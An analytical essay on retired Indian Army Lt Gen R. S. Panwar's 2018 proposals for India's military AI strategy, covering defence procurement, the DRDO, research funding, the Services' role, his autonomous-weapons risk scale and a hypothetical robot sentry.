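# Lt Gen R. S. Panwar's proposals for India's military AI strategy and institutions

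## Who is R. S. Panwar, and what was he writing about?

Ravindra Singh Panwar is a retired lieutenant general of the Indian Army who writes about the military uses of artificial intelligence (AI). He served in the Corps of Signals, which runs the Army's communications networks. In 2018 he published two works on AI in war and what India should do about it. His advice to India is mostly about who should direct the research, who should staff it, and how universities and private firms should take part.

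Panwar's last Army appointment was as commandant of the Military College of Telecommunication Engineering (MCTE) at Mhow, in central India, where the Corps of Signals trains its people. The contributors' notes in Rajagopalan's *Future Warfare and Technology* (2022), which includes one of his essays, also list him as the corps's 57th Colonel Commandant, a largely ceremonial position at its head. He also holds a doctorate. This background made him a specialist in the technology as well as a user who depended on equipment that other people designed. His experience gives his account some authority, but it also places him on one side of a dispute in which Indian officers and the state laboratories that work for them have blamed each other for decades for late and disappointing equipment.

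Since retiring, Panwar has taken part in unofficial international talks on military AI. He belongs to a team of experts under INHR, a Geneva non-profit that helps others gain access to the United Nations. *Mitigation of Risks in AI-Enabled Military Systems*, the United Service Institution of India's account of a panel discussion, lists him as a Distinguished Fellow. It reports that the team had by then spent two years steering a "Track-II" dialogue, in which experts from rival countries meet without negotiating for their governments. The participants came from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and India. Panwar's colleagues on the team included John Shanahan, the retired American general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

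### His writings on India and military AI

Panwar's earliest relevant text is *Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, a short comment dated 31 January 2018. He wrote it for the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (IDSA), a New Delhi think tank that the Ministry of Defence (MoD) funds. It is mostly about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. Panwar discusses India's own preparations only near the end, where he finds a "void" in doctrine and long-range planning for AI and robotics. He calls for a radically different approach that involves specialists and is driven by senior leaders, but he does not propose any new body or procedure.

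Panwar set out his proposals in detail in mid-2018, in a monograph for the United Service Institution of India (USI), a military study institution in New Delhi. The monograph has the same main title as the IDSA comment, with the subtitle *A Raging Debate and Way Forward for the Indian Armed Forces*. Its first part covers the legal, ethical and operational dispute over autonomous weapons. The second part is about India and is the main source for everything he proposed. According to the USI's summary, it covers the country's preparedness, technological gaps and institutional limitations, followed by a roadmap for research, industry, military structures and cooperation with universities.

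The IDSA comment came out just before the MoD set up its Task Force on military AI in February 2018, and the monograph came out a few months after. The Defence AI Council (DAIC) and the Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA) followed only in 2019, so the monograph's general complaint about Indian defence research could not have been about either body, although readers today may easily take it that way.

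He returned to the subject several times. In 2019 he published an article in the USI's journal under nearly the same title as the IDSA comment. His essay in the Rajagopalan volume, "AI and the Rise of Autonomous Weapons", has a short passage on India headed "Taking baby steps". In it he describes the DAIC and the DAIPA without assessing them, and limits his criticism to the armed forces and the state laboratories. He published a book chapter on rating the risks of military AI in 2024, and he also writes a blog, Future Wars.

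Much of India's public discussion of military AI takes place in writing of this kind. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) counts the publications of military research institutes such as the USI among the important sources for tracing that discussion, alongside ministry reports and the armed forces' doctrinal papers. Such texts are useful for learning what a well-placed officer thought, but they are weaker evidence of what the laboratories were doing at the time, because much of that work is secret and Panwar, like other retired officers, based his published arguments on public information.

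### His starting premise

Panwar considers military AI urgent for India because he believes AI and robotics, after decades of false starts, will bring the next revolution in military affairs, a change in technology large enough to alter how armies fight. He argues that the major powers will keep developing autonomous weapons whatever the United Nations adopts. India, which plans for a war against China and Pakistan together with an insurgency at home, would then be exposed if it had no such weapons of its own.

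The second step was the best supported when he wrote. In the IDSA comment he cites a reported $18 billion in the Pentagon's multi-year defence programme, a substantial part of it for robotics, autonomous systems and human-machine collaboration. He also cites China's decision to make AI research a national priority and Vladimir Putin's prediction that the leading country in AI would dominate world affairs. These budgets and intentions make it hard to believe that the large powers would hold back, but they are much weaker evidence that the technology will work as its sponsors hope.

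The weapons Panwar names in 2018 support that first step less than they seem to. They include the American Phalanx gun, which defends ships against missiles, and the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area and dives on enemy radars. Both can find and attack a target without a human decision. But in his essay in the Rajagopalan volume, Panwar classes the Phalanx and the Harop, the Harpy's successor, as non-AI systems, and notes that autonomy does not have to rest on machine learning. The Phalanx's decades of service show that a machine can be trusted with a narrow defensive job, but that is far from evidence of a revolution in warfare.

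By 2022 he had more relevant examples. In the fighting in Gaza in May 2021, Israeli forces used AI to identify targets from intercepted signals, imagery, human sources and geographical data. According to a United Nations report, a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, hunted fighters in Libya on its own in 2020, though Panwar notes that the manufacturer denied the drone could do so. He expected the revolution to unfold over about two decades, so neither case could show whether he was right.

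The essay also explains more clearly what he means by military AI. He uses the "OODA loop", a standard military model of decision-making with four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. In a weapon system, these steps link the sensor to the person who decides and then to the weapon that fires. AI can be used at every step. It can recognise a target in sensor data, rank several targets by priority, advise on whether to attack, and guide the missile. Military AI therefore includes a lot of software that doesn't fire weapons, including programs for logistics and maintenance.

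This breadth matters for the third step. Panwar's 2018 list of uses for India includes drone swarms for surveillance, robot sentries against infiltration across the border, armed drones, and the robots that Indian forces already used to disarm improvised bombs. Several of these don't require a machine that can decide to kill. A reader who doubts that India must have fully autonomous weapons can still accept that it needs people who can build and test military AI, and the institutional argument requires only the second claim. Panwar doesn't separate the two claims, probably because he believed both.

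He later became a little more hopeful about a treaty. In 2018 he expected research to go ahead unhindered by any convention. In 2022 he still thought it futile to expect the great powers to forgo AI, and noted that years of talks had produced no consensus on how much control humans should keep. But he ended by hoping that responsible development would eventually lead to a binding agreement.

### Who does what in Indian defence technology

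Panwar's proposals would move responsibility from some organisations to others, so they are hard to follow without knowing who held it in 2018.

The MoD, a civilian ministry under the defence minister, is at the top. It controls the defence budget and signs the large contracts. Career civil servants run most of its departments, including the Department of Defence Production, which oversees the state-owned arms firms.

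The ministry's research arm is the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), a network of some fifty state laboratories that design missiles, radars and vehicles, among other things. The most relevant here is the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR) in Bengaluru, which Panwar calls the primary laboratory for AI research. Other DRDO establishments work on robotic vehicles, including Daksh, a remotely operated bomb-disposal machine.

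The Army, Navy and Air Force, which Indian writers call the Services, are the users. They say what they need, test what the designers offer and operate what the ministry buys. They do little of the research themselves, although the Navy has long designed many of its own warships. Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff (HQ IDS), a joint planning headquarters that the government created in 2001, sits above the three Services and is responsible for merging their requirements into one long-term plan.

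State-owned companies and the government's ordnance factories did most of the manufacturing. The companies included Hindustan Aeronautics, which builds aircraft, and Bharat Electronics, which makes radars and radios. Private companies have been allowed to make arms since 2001. By 2018 a few large groups, including Tata and Larsen & Toubro, had substantial defence businesses, but the state firms still received most of the work. India's big software companies, which employed much of the country's programming talent, earned their money outside defence.

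The Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's leading public engineering universities, are outside this chain. They educate many sought-after engineers and do defence research under grants or contracts, often from the DRDO. A professor with a good idea for the Army had no regular way to show it to a soldier.

### From a need to a purchase

When Panwar wrote, the Defence Procurement Procedure 2016 (DPP 2016) set the rules for major purchases. One of his examples, a robot sentry for the border, shows how they worked.

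The idea would first have to be included in the military's plans. HQ IDS and the Services prepared a fifteen-year plan, and shorter plans broke it down into purchases the budget might cover. The fifteen-year plan was classified, so companies saw only a public extract, the Technology Perspective and Capability Roadmap (TPCR), which described in general terms what the Services expected to need. A company deciding whether to spend its own money on sentry robots had little other information.

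The Army would then find out what was available on the market and write its "qualitative requirements", which would specify how far the robot must see, in what weather and for how many hours. Next it would ask the ministry for an "acceptance of necessity", the formal decision that the need is real. For large purchases this came from the Defence Acquisition Council, which the defence minister chairs. The same decision fixed the category of purchase. The rules ranked equipment that Indian firms had designed, developed and made first, and direct purchases from the world market last.

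Only then could the ministry invite bids. Each firm submitted a technical offer and a separate sealed price. A committee checked the technical offers against the requirements, and the Army held field trials of the robots that qualified. The firms paid to bring their equipment to the trials. The ministry then opened the prices of the firms that had passed and negotiated with the lowest bidder. Whoever had financial authority for a sum of that size approved the deal, with a cabinet committee approving the largest, and the ministry signed it.

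If nobody already had a robot to sell, there were two main ways to get one developed in India. The Army could ask the DRDO, which would build a prototype with public money, hand it over for trials and pass the design to a manufacturer, usually a state-owned one. Or the ministry could use the "Make" procedure, under which Indian firms developed the prototype. The government paid up to 90 per cent of the development cost in a Make-I project, while in a Make-II project the firm paid all of it and hoped for an order.

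Under both routes, soldiers wrote the requirement and later judged the result, while the scientists or the firm handled the years of work in between. That arrangement is tolerable for a rifle but fits badly with the software Panwar describes in his 2022 essay, which learns from data, can fail abruptly in situations its training did not cover, and may keep changing after it enters service. If the Army wants a robot to tell an infiltrator from a shepherd, it has to repeatedly supply pictures of both, look at the mistakes and send the developers back to work. DPP 2016 did not forbid such an exchange, but nobody had much reason to begin one when the Army fixed the requirement at the start and held the trial at the end.

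## Why did he think India was falling behind?

Panwar thought this system was failing at nearly every stage, more because of poor organisation than a lack of talent. Few people doubted that India had the talent. In *India Should Be Ready To Reap Military Potential Of AI*, Reddy (2018) pointed to the country's vast pool of skilled people and growing number of start-ups, and thought they could supply home-grown military systems if India made proper use of them. The Indian half of Panwar's monograph, from mid-2018, largely explains why India had not done so.

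### Doctrine and plans

The Services had no concept papers on AI. A force uses these papers to work out how it would fight with a new technology before ordering any. An officer writing the requirement for a robot sentry needs some idea of where it will stand, what it may decide alone and whom it will alert. Otherwise, the officer will write a vague requirement or none.

Panwar based his criticism of India's planning on a count of terms in the February 2018 edition of the Ministry of Defence's Technology Perspective and Capability Roadmap (TPCR). That edition has 221 entries, but the terms "artificial intelligence" and "robotics" never appear in it, and "autonomous" appears only once, in the entry for a navigation system.

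The count makes the roadmap look emptier than it was. ThePrint's *Submarine-launched drones, combat UAVs, aircraft carrier part of India's future buy list* (2018) reports that the same list includes robotic systems to disarm improvised bombs in towns, and combat drones that can fly for more than 24 hours and hit moving targets from at least 20 kilometres away. FORCE (2018), an Indian defence magazine, put the Army and Navy's need for medium-altitude, long-endurance drones at 100 to 150. The Services wanted unmanned machines, but the specifications in these reports are mostly about endurance, altitude and range. They include little about what the machines should be able to work out for themselves, which was what Panwar was looking for.

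The TPCR may also have deliberately left out AI projects that were in the classified plan. It is only the public version of that plan, as the Delhi Policy Group noted in *Def Expo 2018 and Beyond* (2018). Separately, the Army's *Compendium of Problem Definition Statements* (2018) set out dozens of technical problems for outsiders to solve, including an augmented-reality system to help soldiers find faults in their equipment. The count is therefore weak evidence of what the Services were planning. It is better evidence of what industry could know, since companies had no reason to hire people for AI projects they didn't know about.

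The missing words may reflect slow planning more than indifference to AI. According to IDSA's *Technology Perspective and Capability Roadmap 2013*, the previous edition drew on the long-term plan for 2012–27, which the Defence Acquisition Council approved in April 2012. The 2018 edition looked ahead to much the same period. If its drafters were still relying on that plan, it predated the image-recognition results of late 2012 that set off the boom in machine learning. Slow planning would probably still have worried Panwar.

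Other work supports his complaint about doctrine. Bommakanti's *AI in the Indian Armed Services* surveyed the Services' individual and joint doctrines and found that AI had a limited place in them or none. It also found that all three Services were nevertheless using AI in some form. Individual officers were also thinking about the subject. One serving Air Force officer was writing a study of AI and warfare, IDSA's *Future Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*.

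Panwar treated the lack of doctrine as a cause of delay, whereas HQ IDS later expected doctrine to follow once activity had picked up. In its *Primer on AI for Armed Forces*, written after the creation of the DAIPA, HQ IDS planned to prepare a joint doctrine only "once sufficient traction is built". Experience with a few working systems probably does make for better doctrine, but the procurement rules required a stated need before the Services could buy those systems.

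### The state laboratories

Panwar argued that the DRDO recruits poorly, delivers late and is not accountable to the people who will use its products. The lack of accountability matters most to his argument, because the Army can complain about a late robot but can't dismiss the project's director or move the budget to a competing laboratory. In his IDSA comment in January, Panwar had already said that occasional contact between the defence establishment and CAIR was not enough to spur the laboratory into timely work. He added that the DRDO, given its record, was unlikely to develop complex autonomous weapons soon.

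He named no project to support that judgement, but Indian readers would have known of examples such as the Tejas light fighter, which an agency under the DRDO designed. The government approved the Tejas in 1983, and the Air Force formed its first squadron of them in 2016.

Panwar grants that the DRDO doesn't have to make a profit and that its scientists have some knowledge of military work. Both advantages matter a good deal in AI. A program that distinguishes infiltrators from shepherds on a mountain border has only one customer, so no software company would build it for the open market. The pictures needed to train it belong to the Army, and many are secret, which gives a state laboratory with cleared staff an advantage.

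In replies to Parliament over the years, the Defence Ministry has attributed the DRDO's late projects to technologies that India had to develop from scratch, foreign refusals to sell components, and a lack of test facilities. It has also blamed military users who changed their requirements midway or drew out the trials. These explanations suit the DRDO, but they have some merit. If a laboratory has to rebuild a radar because the Air Force now wants a longer range, the project will be late however well the laboratory recruits.

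The laboratories were also interested in robots. DRDO (2018) devoted its March–April bulletin to unmanned ground vehicles, listing roles from bomb disposal and work in contaminated areas to active combat. The bulletin is partly publicity, and a list of possible roles isn't evidence of a machine that soldiers trust, but it does show that the DRDO was thinking well beyond the bomb-disposal robots it had already supplied. It can't show whether any of this would reach the troops, which is what Panwar doubted.

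### Money and researchers

Panwar also compares India's research effort with those of the United States, China and Israel. His figures come from the Economic Survey's *Transforming Science and Technology in India*, a chapter in the Indian government's annual review of the economy for 2017–18. The Survey gives the following for 2015, with the share spent by business worked out from its totals:

| Country | Research spending (billion dollars, purchasing-power parity) | Share of GDP | Share spent by business | Researchers per million people |
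|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 479 | 2.8% | 71% | 4,231 |
| China | 371 | 2.0% | 77% | 1,113 |
| Israel | 12.2 | 4.3% | 84% | 8,255 |
| India | 48.1 | 0.8% | 35% | 156 |

Panwar made two mistakes in using these figures. He gives Israel's share of GDP as 4.8 per cent, which doesn't affect his argument. More importantly, he leaves out the label "purchasing-power parity", meaning that the conversion into dollars adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. If $48.1 billion was 0.8 per cent of GDP, the Indian economy was worth about $6 trillion, nearly three times its actual size in 2015 at market exchange rates. At market rates, India spent roughly $17 billion, and the United States outspent it by nearly thirty to one rather than ten to one. Parity is the fairer measure for engineers' salaries, but a laboratory pays the market rate for imported processors. Leaving out the label therefore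 makes India look better off than it was and Panwar's case look weaker.

The Survey's text puts India's research spending at about 0.6 per cent of GDP, but another of its tables gives 0.7 per cent for 2016–17. India is far behind on any of these figures. Poor countries normally spend less on research than rich ones, but the Survey found that India spent too little even for its level of income.

These figures cover all research, including crop science and medicine, so they do not explain why military AI in particular was late. Defence received a large share of the government's research spending. The Survey lists eight main science agencies, which together spent 35,034 crore rupees in 2014–15 (a crore is ten million). The DRDO accounted for 13,258 crore of that, or 38 per cent, more than twice as much as the Department of Space. This was still only about $2.2 billion for missiles, radars, vehicles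 and everything else, so the DRDO could fairly say it was short of money compared with its American or Chinese counterparts, though hardly compared with other Indian laboratories.

The comparison with India's space programme supports Panwar's argument better than his international figures do. The Survey praises India's Mars probe as an example of advanced research at low cost, and the organisation that built it had less than half the DRDO's budget. That organisation also operates the spacecraft it designs, so no separate user writes a requirement, waits ten years and then rejects the result. Panwar disliked that separation between developer and user at the DRDO. But missiles and tanks are different products from space probes, and one success proves little about either organisation.

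India had 156 researchers per million people in 2015, or about 200,000 in total. For a handful of military AI projects, the total matters more than the rate, and India had roughly three times as many researchers as Israel. But China had more than seven times as many as India. Any new military research body would have to recruit from the same pool as the DRDO, in competition with software companies that pay better. Weak recruitment is therefore partly a national problem, which a change of management would not fix.

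### Companies and universities

Private companies lead AI research in most of the world. In his January comment, Panwar regretted that India had produced no equivalent of Google or Baidu despite its strong software industry. He also found that the "Make" procedure had produced no breakthrough, despite government funding of up to 90 per cent.

He was right about the result, but the 90 per cent rate was new. DPP 2016 had raised it from 80 per cent. Two years is a short time to develop military equipment, so in 2018 he was mostly seeing the failure of the older terms. Even those were generous, which suggests that development money was not the main obstacle. Firms make their profit from production, so a subsidised prototype is a poor investment if no order follows.

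According to the Survey, another obstacle was the rule that government buyers must take the lowest bid, which was unsuited to advanced research because speed and quality decide whether a product succeeds. The "Make" procedure addressed the cost of development but did little about the lowest-bid rule.

By then the government had begun to try something else. On 12 April 2018 the prime minister launched Innovations for Defence Excellence (iDEX), a scheme for bringing start-ups to work on the Services' problems, according to the Indian Ministry of Defence's *Year End Review* (2018). Panwar's monograph came out soon afterwards and doesn't mention it. The scheme had no results yet, but leaving it out makes the official position look more static than it was.

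In defence, businesses' small share of research in the table is partly the result of the state keeping research for itself, since private firms could not make arms at all until 2001. The state may also have done the research because private firms did so little. A ministry that wanted a new radar in the 1980s had hardly any private laboratories to ask. As late as 2017, according to an analysis that the Survey cites, only 26 Indian companies were among the world's 2,500 largest spenders on research, against 301 Chinese ones, and 19 of the 26 were in pharmaceuticals, cars or software.

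Indian firms invested in research when they saw a market. By the Survey's figures, the private share of national research rose from a quarter in 2004–05 to an estimated 42 per cent in 2016–17. This fits Panwar's view that the defence market was putting firms off. But a drug maker's laboratory is of little use to a drone programme, so even if defence contracts improved, it might be some years before there were companies able to carry them out.

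The eligibility conditions in DPP 2016 allowed companies but not universities to take part, so an Indian Institute of Technology with a promising method for recognising targets could not contract directly with the ministry to develop it. It had to get DRDO funding or find a firm that would bid. Panwar objected that this excluded people whose knowledge the Services badly needed.

The rule suited AI badly, because a small academic group can produce useful AI work without a factory. But changing it would not have brought in many universities quickly, because they did little of the country's research. They accounted for about $2 billion of India's $48.1 billion in research spending, or 4 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the United States. The Survey traces this to a decision in the 1950s to concentrate publicly funded research in specialised government institutes, which left universities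 mostly to teach. The procurement rules did not cause that weakness, but they did not help the institutes that had overcome it.

### The Services' own part

Panwar, himself a retired general, blames the Services as well as civilians. The Services had left the development of equipment they would fight with to people who would not use it in combat. They also had more influence than they used. Officers write requirements, run trials and staff the project management offices, which steer development on the user's behalf.

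The officers in those offices have to know enough to agree or object when scientists report that a target-recognition program needs another year. Panwar's complaint is that they are usually not specialists and stay for three years or less. Major development projects last much longer, so an officer may draft a requirement and leave before the first prototype exists. The successor has to learn the subject from the beginning and may want something different, which would help explain the DRDO's complaint about changing requirements.

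The Army moves its officers because they need command experience and a range of appointments to be promoted, and because an officer fresh from the border knows things that a long-serving engineer may have forgotten. Short postings also don't prove that a handover delayed any particular project. Showing that would require comparing the histories of projects with stable and unstable leadership, and most of those records are closed. It is still plausible that handovers cause delays, especially in machine learning projects, which need a user who stays involved.

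Panwar contrasts this arrangement with that of the US Army, which has its own research centres. Those centres work for the force that will use their products, and they keep their expertise for decades. But most of their scientists and engineers are career civilians, so the comparison supports employing permanent experts in the Indian Army much more strongly than it supports making those experts soldiers.

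His Indian example, the Navy's Weapons and Electronics Systems Engineering Establishment (WESEE), is more persuasive. WESEE develops the systems that link a warship's sensors to its weapons. It works under the same ministry as the Army and alongside the same DRDO, so the Army can't say that Indian conditions rule out such a body. But the Navy has some advantages. Each new class of ship it designs needs the same kind of integration, which gives WESEE a steady supply of related work. The Navy also has engineering and electrical branches in which officers can make a technical career. The Army's possible uses of AI are more varied, from border sentries to spare-parts supply, and it would have to decide which of them deserved a permanent team. MCTE, the college Panwar had commanded, was one of the few places where the Army already trained officers in the relevant engineering.

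## What did he propose, and would it work?

In his 2018 monograph, Panwar proposed putting the Army, Navy and Air Force "at the fulcrum" of military AI research. They would direct the work, industry and universities would carry it out, and the government would support it. The DRDO would run parallel projects, but the Services would no longer have to wait for them.

He based this division of labour on each party's strengths and weaknesses. Companies had engineers and capital, but they knew little about fighting and had no reason to invest unless they expected orders. Universities followed the latest research but seldom turned it into equipment that worked in the field. The DRDO knew more about military needs than either, but Panwar did not trust it to deliver. The government had the money and wrote the rules, but would not use the equipment. The Services were short of engineers, but their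 people would depend on the equipment in a war.

That gives the Services the strongest reason to insist on equipment that works, but they lack the ability to develop it. Most of Panwar's detailed proposals are meant to build that ability.

### Doctrine, lead agencies and officers

Panwar wanted a joint doctrine for military AI and a separate one for each Service. The three Services could then share limits on machine decisions while each worked out its own uses for AI.

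Within the Army, he wanted the Corps of Signals, working through MCTE, to lead on AI. The Corps of Electronics and Mechanical Engineers, which maintains and repairs the Army's equipment, would lead on robotics. A professor or start-up with a promising idea would then know whom to approach. But the split is awkward for robots that use AI, because their software and hardware have to be designed together.

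He also wanted officers to learn more about AI. A few need to know enough engineering to judge a developer's work, and far more need to know when to distrust a machine. In his chapter of Schraagen's *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), Panwar wrote that techniques for making AI explain its output were still immature, so commanders needed training to avoid trusting its advice too much or too little. Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a serving officer, made a similar point in March 2026. He argued that commanders must understand which datasets a system uses and whether its analysis could be flawed or manipulated, according to RNA Media's *Commanders Must Be Technocrats* (2026).

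### Projects and the people who run them

The Services would learn through pilot projects lasting two to five years. Much of the research would take place in university innovation centres funded jointly by defence and industry.

Panwar's model for the centres was the Joint University Microelectronics Program (JUMP), which began in the United States in 2018. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, and a consortium of chip and defence companies put about $200 million into six university-led centres over five years. One, at Purdue University, worked on brain-inspired computing for machines such as drones.

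JUMP is good evidence that defence and industry can share the cost of university research, but it is a weaker example than it looks. Some of its corporate sponsors sold chips in a huge civilian market, so they could profit from the research even if the Pentagon bought nothing. Border sentries have no such market, so joint funding would be easier to find for problems that civilian firms share, such as recognising objects in poor light. The armed services were also not central to JUMP, since DARPA is outside the American army, navy and air force and answers to the defence secretary's office.

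Each Service would have a project management office to direct the work, led by a two-star specialist. In the Army this would be a major general, who can argue with a laboratory director on fairly equal terms. Managers would stay for the life of a project, which would end the handovers that Panwar blamed for poor supervision. But the Army would have to change its promotion rules, or the best officers would have good reason to avoid a five-year software project.

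The Army has since shown some willingness to keep specialists in place. In The Statesman's *Army restructures Education Corps, focuses on cyber, tech roles*, an Army representative promises that newly recruited experts will stay in their fields and not move to other branches. Some can serve on short-term appointments in the Territorial Army, the part-time reserve, which is a good way to bring in a skilled programmer but does not provide a manager for five years.

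Panwar also wanted the Services to close failing projects early. This is sound advice for AI, where a few months may show that a method won't work, but it conflicts with his advice on tenure. A manager who has spent four years on a robot knows it best but also has the most to lose by cancelling it. The two-star head, who has several projects competing for the same money, would be better placed to decide.

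### What could wait

Panwar proposed making the organisational changes over the next two years, but left the largest change, the transfer of the DRDO's laboratories to the Services, for the long term.

Panwar also favoured gradual change in another 2018 work, *Towards an Effective and Viable Information Warfare Structure*. He preferred a "transformational" approach to a "revolutionary" one because any plan had to start from the forces India already had. Two years is a reasonable time to appoint managers and begin pilots. Moving the laboratories with their civilian staff, budgets and unfinished projects would take much longer, and disputes over who reported to whom could stop useful work.

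It is also unclear who should receive some of the laboratories. The Navy is the obvious new owner for one that designs naval sonars, but CAIR's work on AI is useful to all three Services. If the Army took over CAIR, the Navy and Air Force might depend on a laboratory they did not control, as Panwar thought the Army did in 2018. HQ IDS would be a more natural owner.

### What to build first

Panwar's 2018 examples ranged from bomb-disposal robots to armed drones, which differ greatly in how much harm a mistake can do. His 2024 chapter accounts for such differences with a five-level scale. He places systems on it mainly by how much they do without a person and how their sensors, decision-makers and weapons are linked. He then adjusts the level for whether they are nuclear, purely defensive or aimed at people.

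| Risk level | Systems at this level | What Panwar would require |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Fully autonomous weapons that are nuclear, seek out people, or go on learning in use | No development |
| High | Armed swarms; most other fully autonomous weapons; nuclear weapons with autonomy only in functions such as navigation | The strictest controls |
| Medium | Purely defensive autonomous weapons; non-nuclear weapons that need a human decision to fire | Rigorous but lighter controls |
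| Trust requirements | Software that advises on critical decisions, such as how to attack | Trained commanders and perhaps compulsory explanations |
| Negligible | Software for logistics, maintenance and similar work | Codes of conduct |

He devised the scale to guide safeguards and international talks, and did not present it as a schedule for Indian projects. He suggested that the talks seek agreement on the least risky systems first, then move on to riskier ones. The same order makes sense for an army that is new to AI. A mistake in a program that predicts which lorries will break down would probably do no worse than strand a lorry, and a team working on the program can learn to collect data and to test and update software.

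*How AI Can Help the Indian Armed Forces* (Reddy, 2018) argued that the controversy over autonomous weapons must not obscure AI's many non-lethal military uses. One of these is logistics, where the armed forces could adapt civilian technology. Panwar's plan to rely on private industry therefore suits logistics better than it suits border robots.

### A robot sentry by two routes

Panwar's robot sentry would stand on the Line of Control, the de facto border between Indian- and Pakistani-held Kashmir. He noted in his IDSA comment that South Korea had already placed an armed sentry robot, the SGR-A1, on its border with North Korea. The two histories that follow are hypothetical illustrations.

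On the 2018 route, an officer writes a requirement for a robot that can detect a person at 500 metres in falling snow. Nobody sells a suitable one, so the Army asks the DRDO to build it. The laboratory has few pictures from the border, so it trains the program largely on pictures of its own staff walking across a test range. Four years later the robot goes to Kashmir for trials, where it mistakes goats for crawling men and raises false alarms all night. The officer who wrote the requirement has long since been replaced by one who has seen small drones carry weapons over the border and wants the robot to watch the sky as well. The laboratory can reasonably complain that the Army has changed its mind, and the Army that the robot is useless.

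Under Panwar's proposals, the Army first decides whether the robot sentry may shoot or only give warning. If it chooses warning, one project manager runs the project throughout, with Signals officers responsible for the software and the mechanical engineers for the machine. An innovation centre at an Indian Institute of Technology develops the program, and a company builds a dozen prototypes. During the first winter, soldiers install cameras at a few posts and label what appears in the recordings. The program still mistakes goats for men, but the developers learn of this within weeks. By the third year, the manager can compare the robot's missed intruders and false alarms with those of a soldier using an ordinary thermal camera, and the project ends if the robot does no better.

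The second route is better because mistakes are found while they are still easy to fix. But the DRDO could work this way too, if the Army gave it recordings and a permanent team of soldiers. The example therefore supports close contact between users and developers more strongly than changing who employs the developers. Even if the pilot succeeded, an order for several hundred sentries would still need the ministry's money and approval.

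Choosing between warning and shooting would be harder than any of the engineering, and Panwar's later risk scale does not settle it. In the 2024 chapter he names the SGR-A1 as a purely defensive weapon, which would put an autonomous version at medium risk. But he also says that fully autonomous weapons that seek out people are unacceptable, and a gun that looks for infiltrators seems to fit that description. A fixed sentry gun could still shoot a shepherd by mistake, even if one argues that it waits for people and does not hunt them.

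Panwar treats defensive weapons as less dangerous partly because they usually operate over a country's own territory, where he expects little unintended harm to civilians. That assumption is weak on the Line of Control, where in some sectors Indian villagers live and graze animals beyond India's border fence, on the side from which infiltrators come. If sentries on one stretch see 10,000 people in a year, ten of them infiltrators, and mistake 1% of the others for infiltrators, they will raise about a hundred false alarms. Soldiers can check that many alarms in a year, but an autonomous gun with the same error rate would fire on about a hundred innocent people.

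### Can the Services do the job?

Panwar wanted the Military College of Telecommunication Engineering (MCTE), which he once commanded, to lead the Army's work on AI. He may therefore have overrated it or known less about the alternatives. The best argument for his choice is that the Army had few alternatives, and a new institution would have spent its first years finding teachers and buildings. The choice would be safer if the Army tested it, for example with a review after the first pilot projects, and gave infantry officers a say in projects for the infantry.

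Others have since argued for a larger role for Signals. In a 2026 monograph for the USI, Lieutenant General S. R. R. Aiyengar writes that the corps has grown from a supporting arm into a decisive combat force in the information domain. That is a good reason to involve Signals in cyber operations, electronic warfare and the networks that carry military data, but it helps less in deciding who should direct work on a walking robot or a program for ordering spare parts.

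A more serious problem with transferring the laboratories is that Panwar had little faith in the Services' existing project offices, yet he would eventually have the Services run whole laboratories. His timetable partly addresses this, since the Services would reform the offices first. He could also argue that officers had little reason to become good at development while the DRDO was responsible for it. But then the transfer should depend on results, because if the reformed offices cannot get useful results from a few pilot projects, they are unlikely to do better with thousands of scientists.

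A Service that owned its laboratories might also direct them towards its needs for the next year. Commanders have to be ready for a war that could start tomorrow, so research into a method that may work in fifteen years is easy to cut. The United States has laboratories inside its armed services but keeps DARPA outside them, partly to protect such long-term research. India would need something similar, and a smaller DRDO could fill that role.

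In the meantime, Panwar wanted the DRDO to run parallel projects, although he doubted it could deliver. India would still benefit if the DRDO succeeded, and if it failed, the Army would have an alternative design, which it had usually lacked.

Parallel projects cost more, however, and India had few AI researchers to spare. Two teams working on the same sentry could leave nobody to work on the lorries. Competition would be worthwhile only for the few most important systems, and only if both teams received the same data and went through the same trial. The Services should not judge the trial alone, because one of the teams would be theirs.

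### The question of data

The Indian half of Panwar's monograph has no plan for collecting, labelling or sharing military data. This is a large omission, because without pictures from the border, even a well-staffed innovation centre would have much the same trouble as the DRDO laboratory in the illustration.

Labelling the pictures would be harder than collecting them. Someone has to mark which figures are soldiers, shepherds or goats, and Schraagen warns in his introduction to the 2024 volume that this work is often too burdensome or not feasible. Pictures of infiltrators are the most valuable for training a sentry system, but they are also the rarest, since cameras record thousands of villagers for every infiltrator. The Army could stage crossings with its own soldiers, but the program might then learn to recognise how Indian soldiers move.

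At least some of the data would also have to leave the Army. Recordings from a border post reveal where the cameras are and what they miss, so officers would be reluctant to send them to a campus. A centre would need either a secure room and cleared researchers, or recordings with the sensitive details removed. Each option would cost money or make the data less useful, and someone would need the authority to choose between them. Panwar's model has an advantage because a project office inside the Army could negotiate for its recordings more easily than a company could.

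He later wrote about data as a source of risk, warning in the 2024 chapter that unrepresentative, biased, incorrect or deliberately poisoned data can make a system behave in unintended ways. He wants checks for such faults even in low-risk software for logistics and maintenance. But he does not say who should gather the data or how the Services should share it.

His safety rules make that gap more important. Panwar would ban autonomous weapons that keep learning in use, because they could change in ways nobody had tested, but he would allow periodic software updates after proper testing. A sentry that misjudged a shepherd could not correct itself. The recording would have to go back to the developers, who would retrain the program, test it again and issue a new version. That requires a permanent channel between the border post and the laboratory, and people to run it long after the pilot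 project ends.

Sharing data between the Services is a further difficulty. In *AI in Modern Warfare*, Joshi (2026) argues that AI models need integrated data from all three, since without it they cannot cross-reference information and commanders will lack a complete picture. He thinks the Services are still some way from this, partly because little of the Navy's and Air Force's AI work was visible at a public summit in February 2026. That evidence is thin, since it may reflect the choice of exhibits more than the state of their databases. His general argument for integration is stronger. An aircraft may appear first on a naval radar, then on an Air Force one and finally to an Army air-defence unit. A program with only one of those records is less likely to identify the aircraft or predict where it is going.

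Panwar's separate project offices could make the services' data even harder to combine. Each office would have good reason to choose formats, labels and security rules that suited its own project, and merging the data years later would be slow and expensive. A border sentry system could work with the Army's data alone, but a system for tracking aircraft or ships would need data from the other services. His joint doctrine would have been a natural place to set common standards, which HQ IDS could have enforced.

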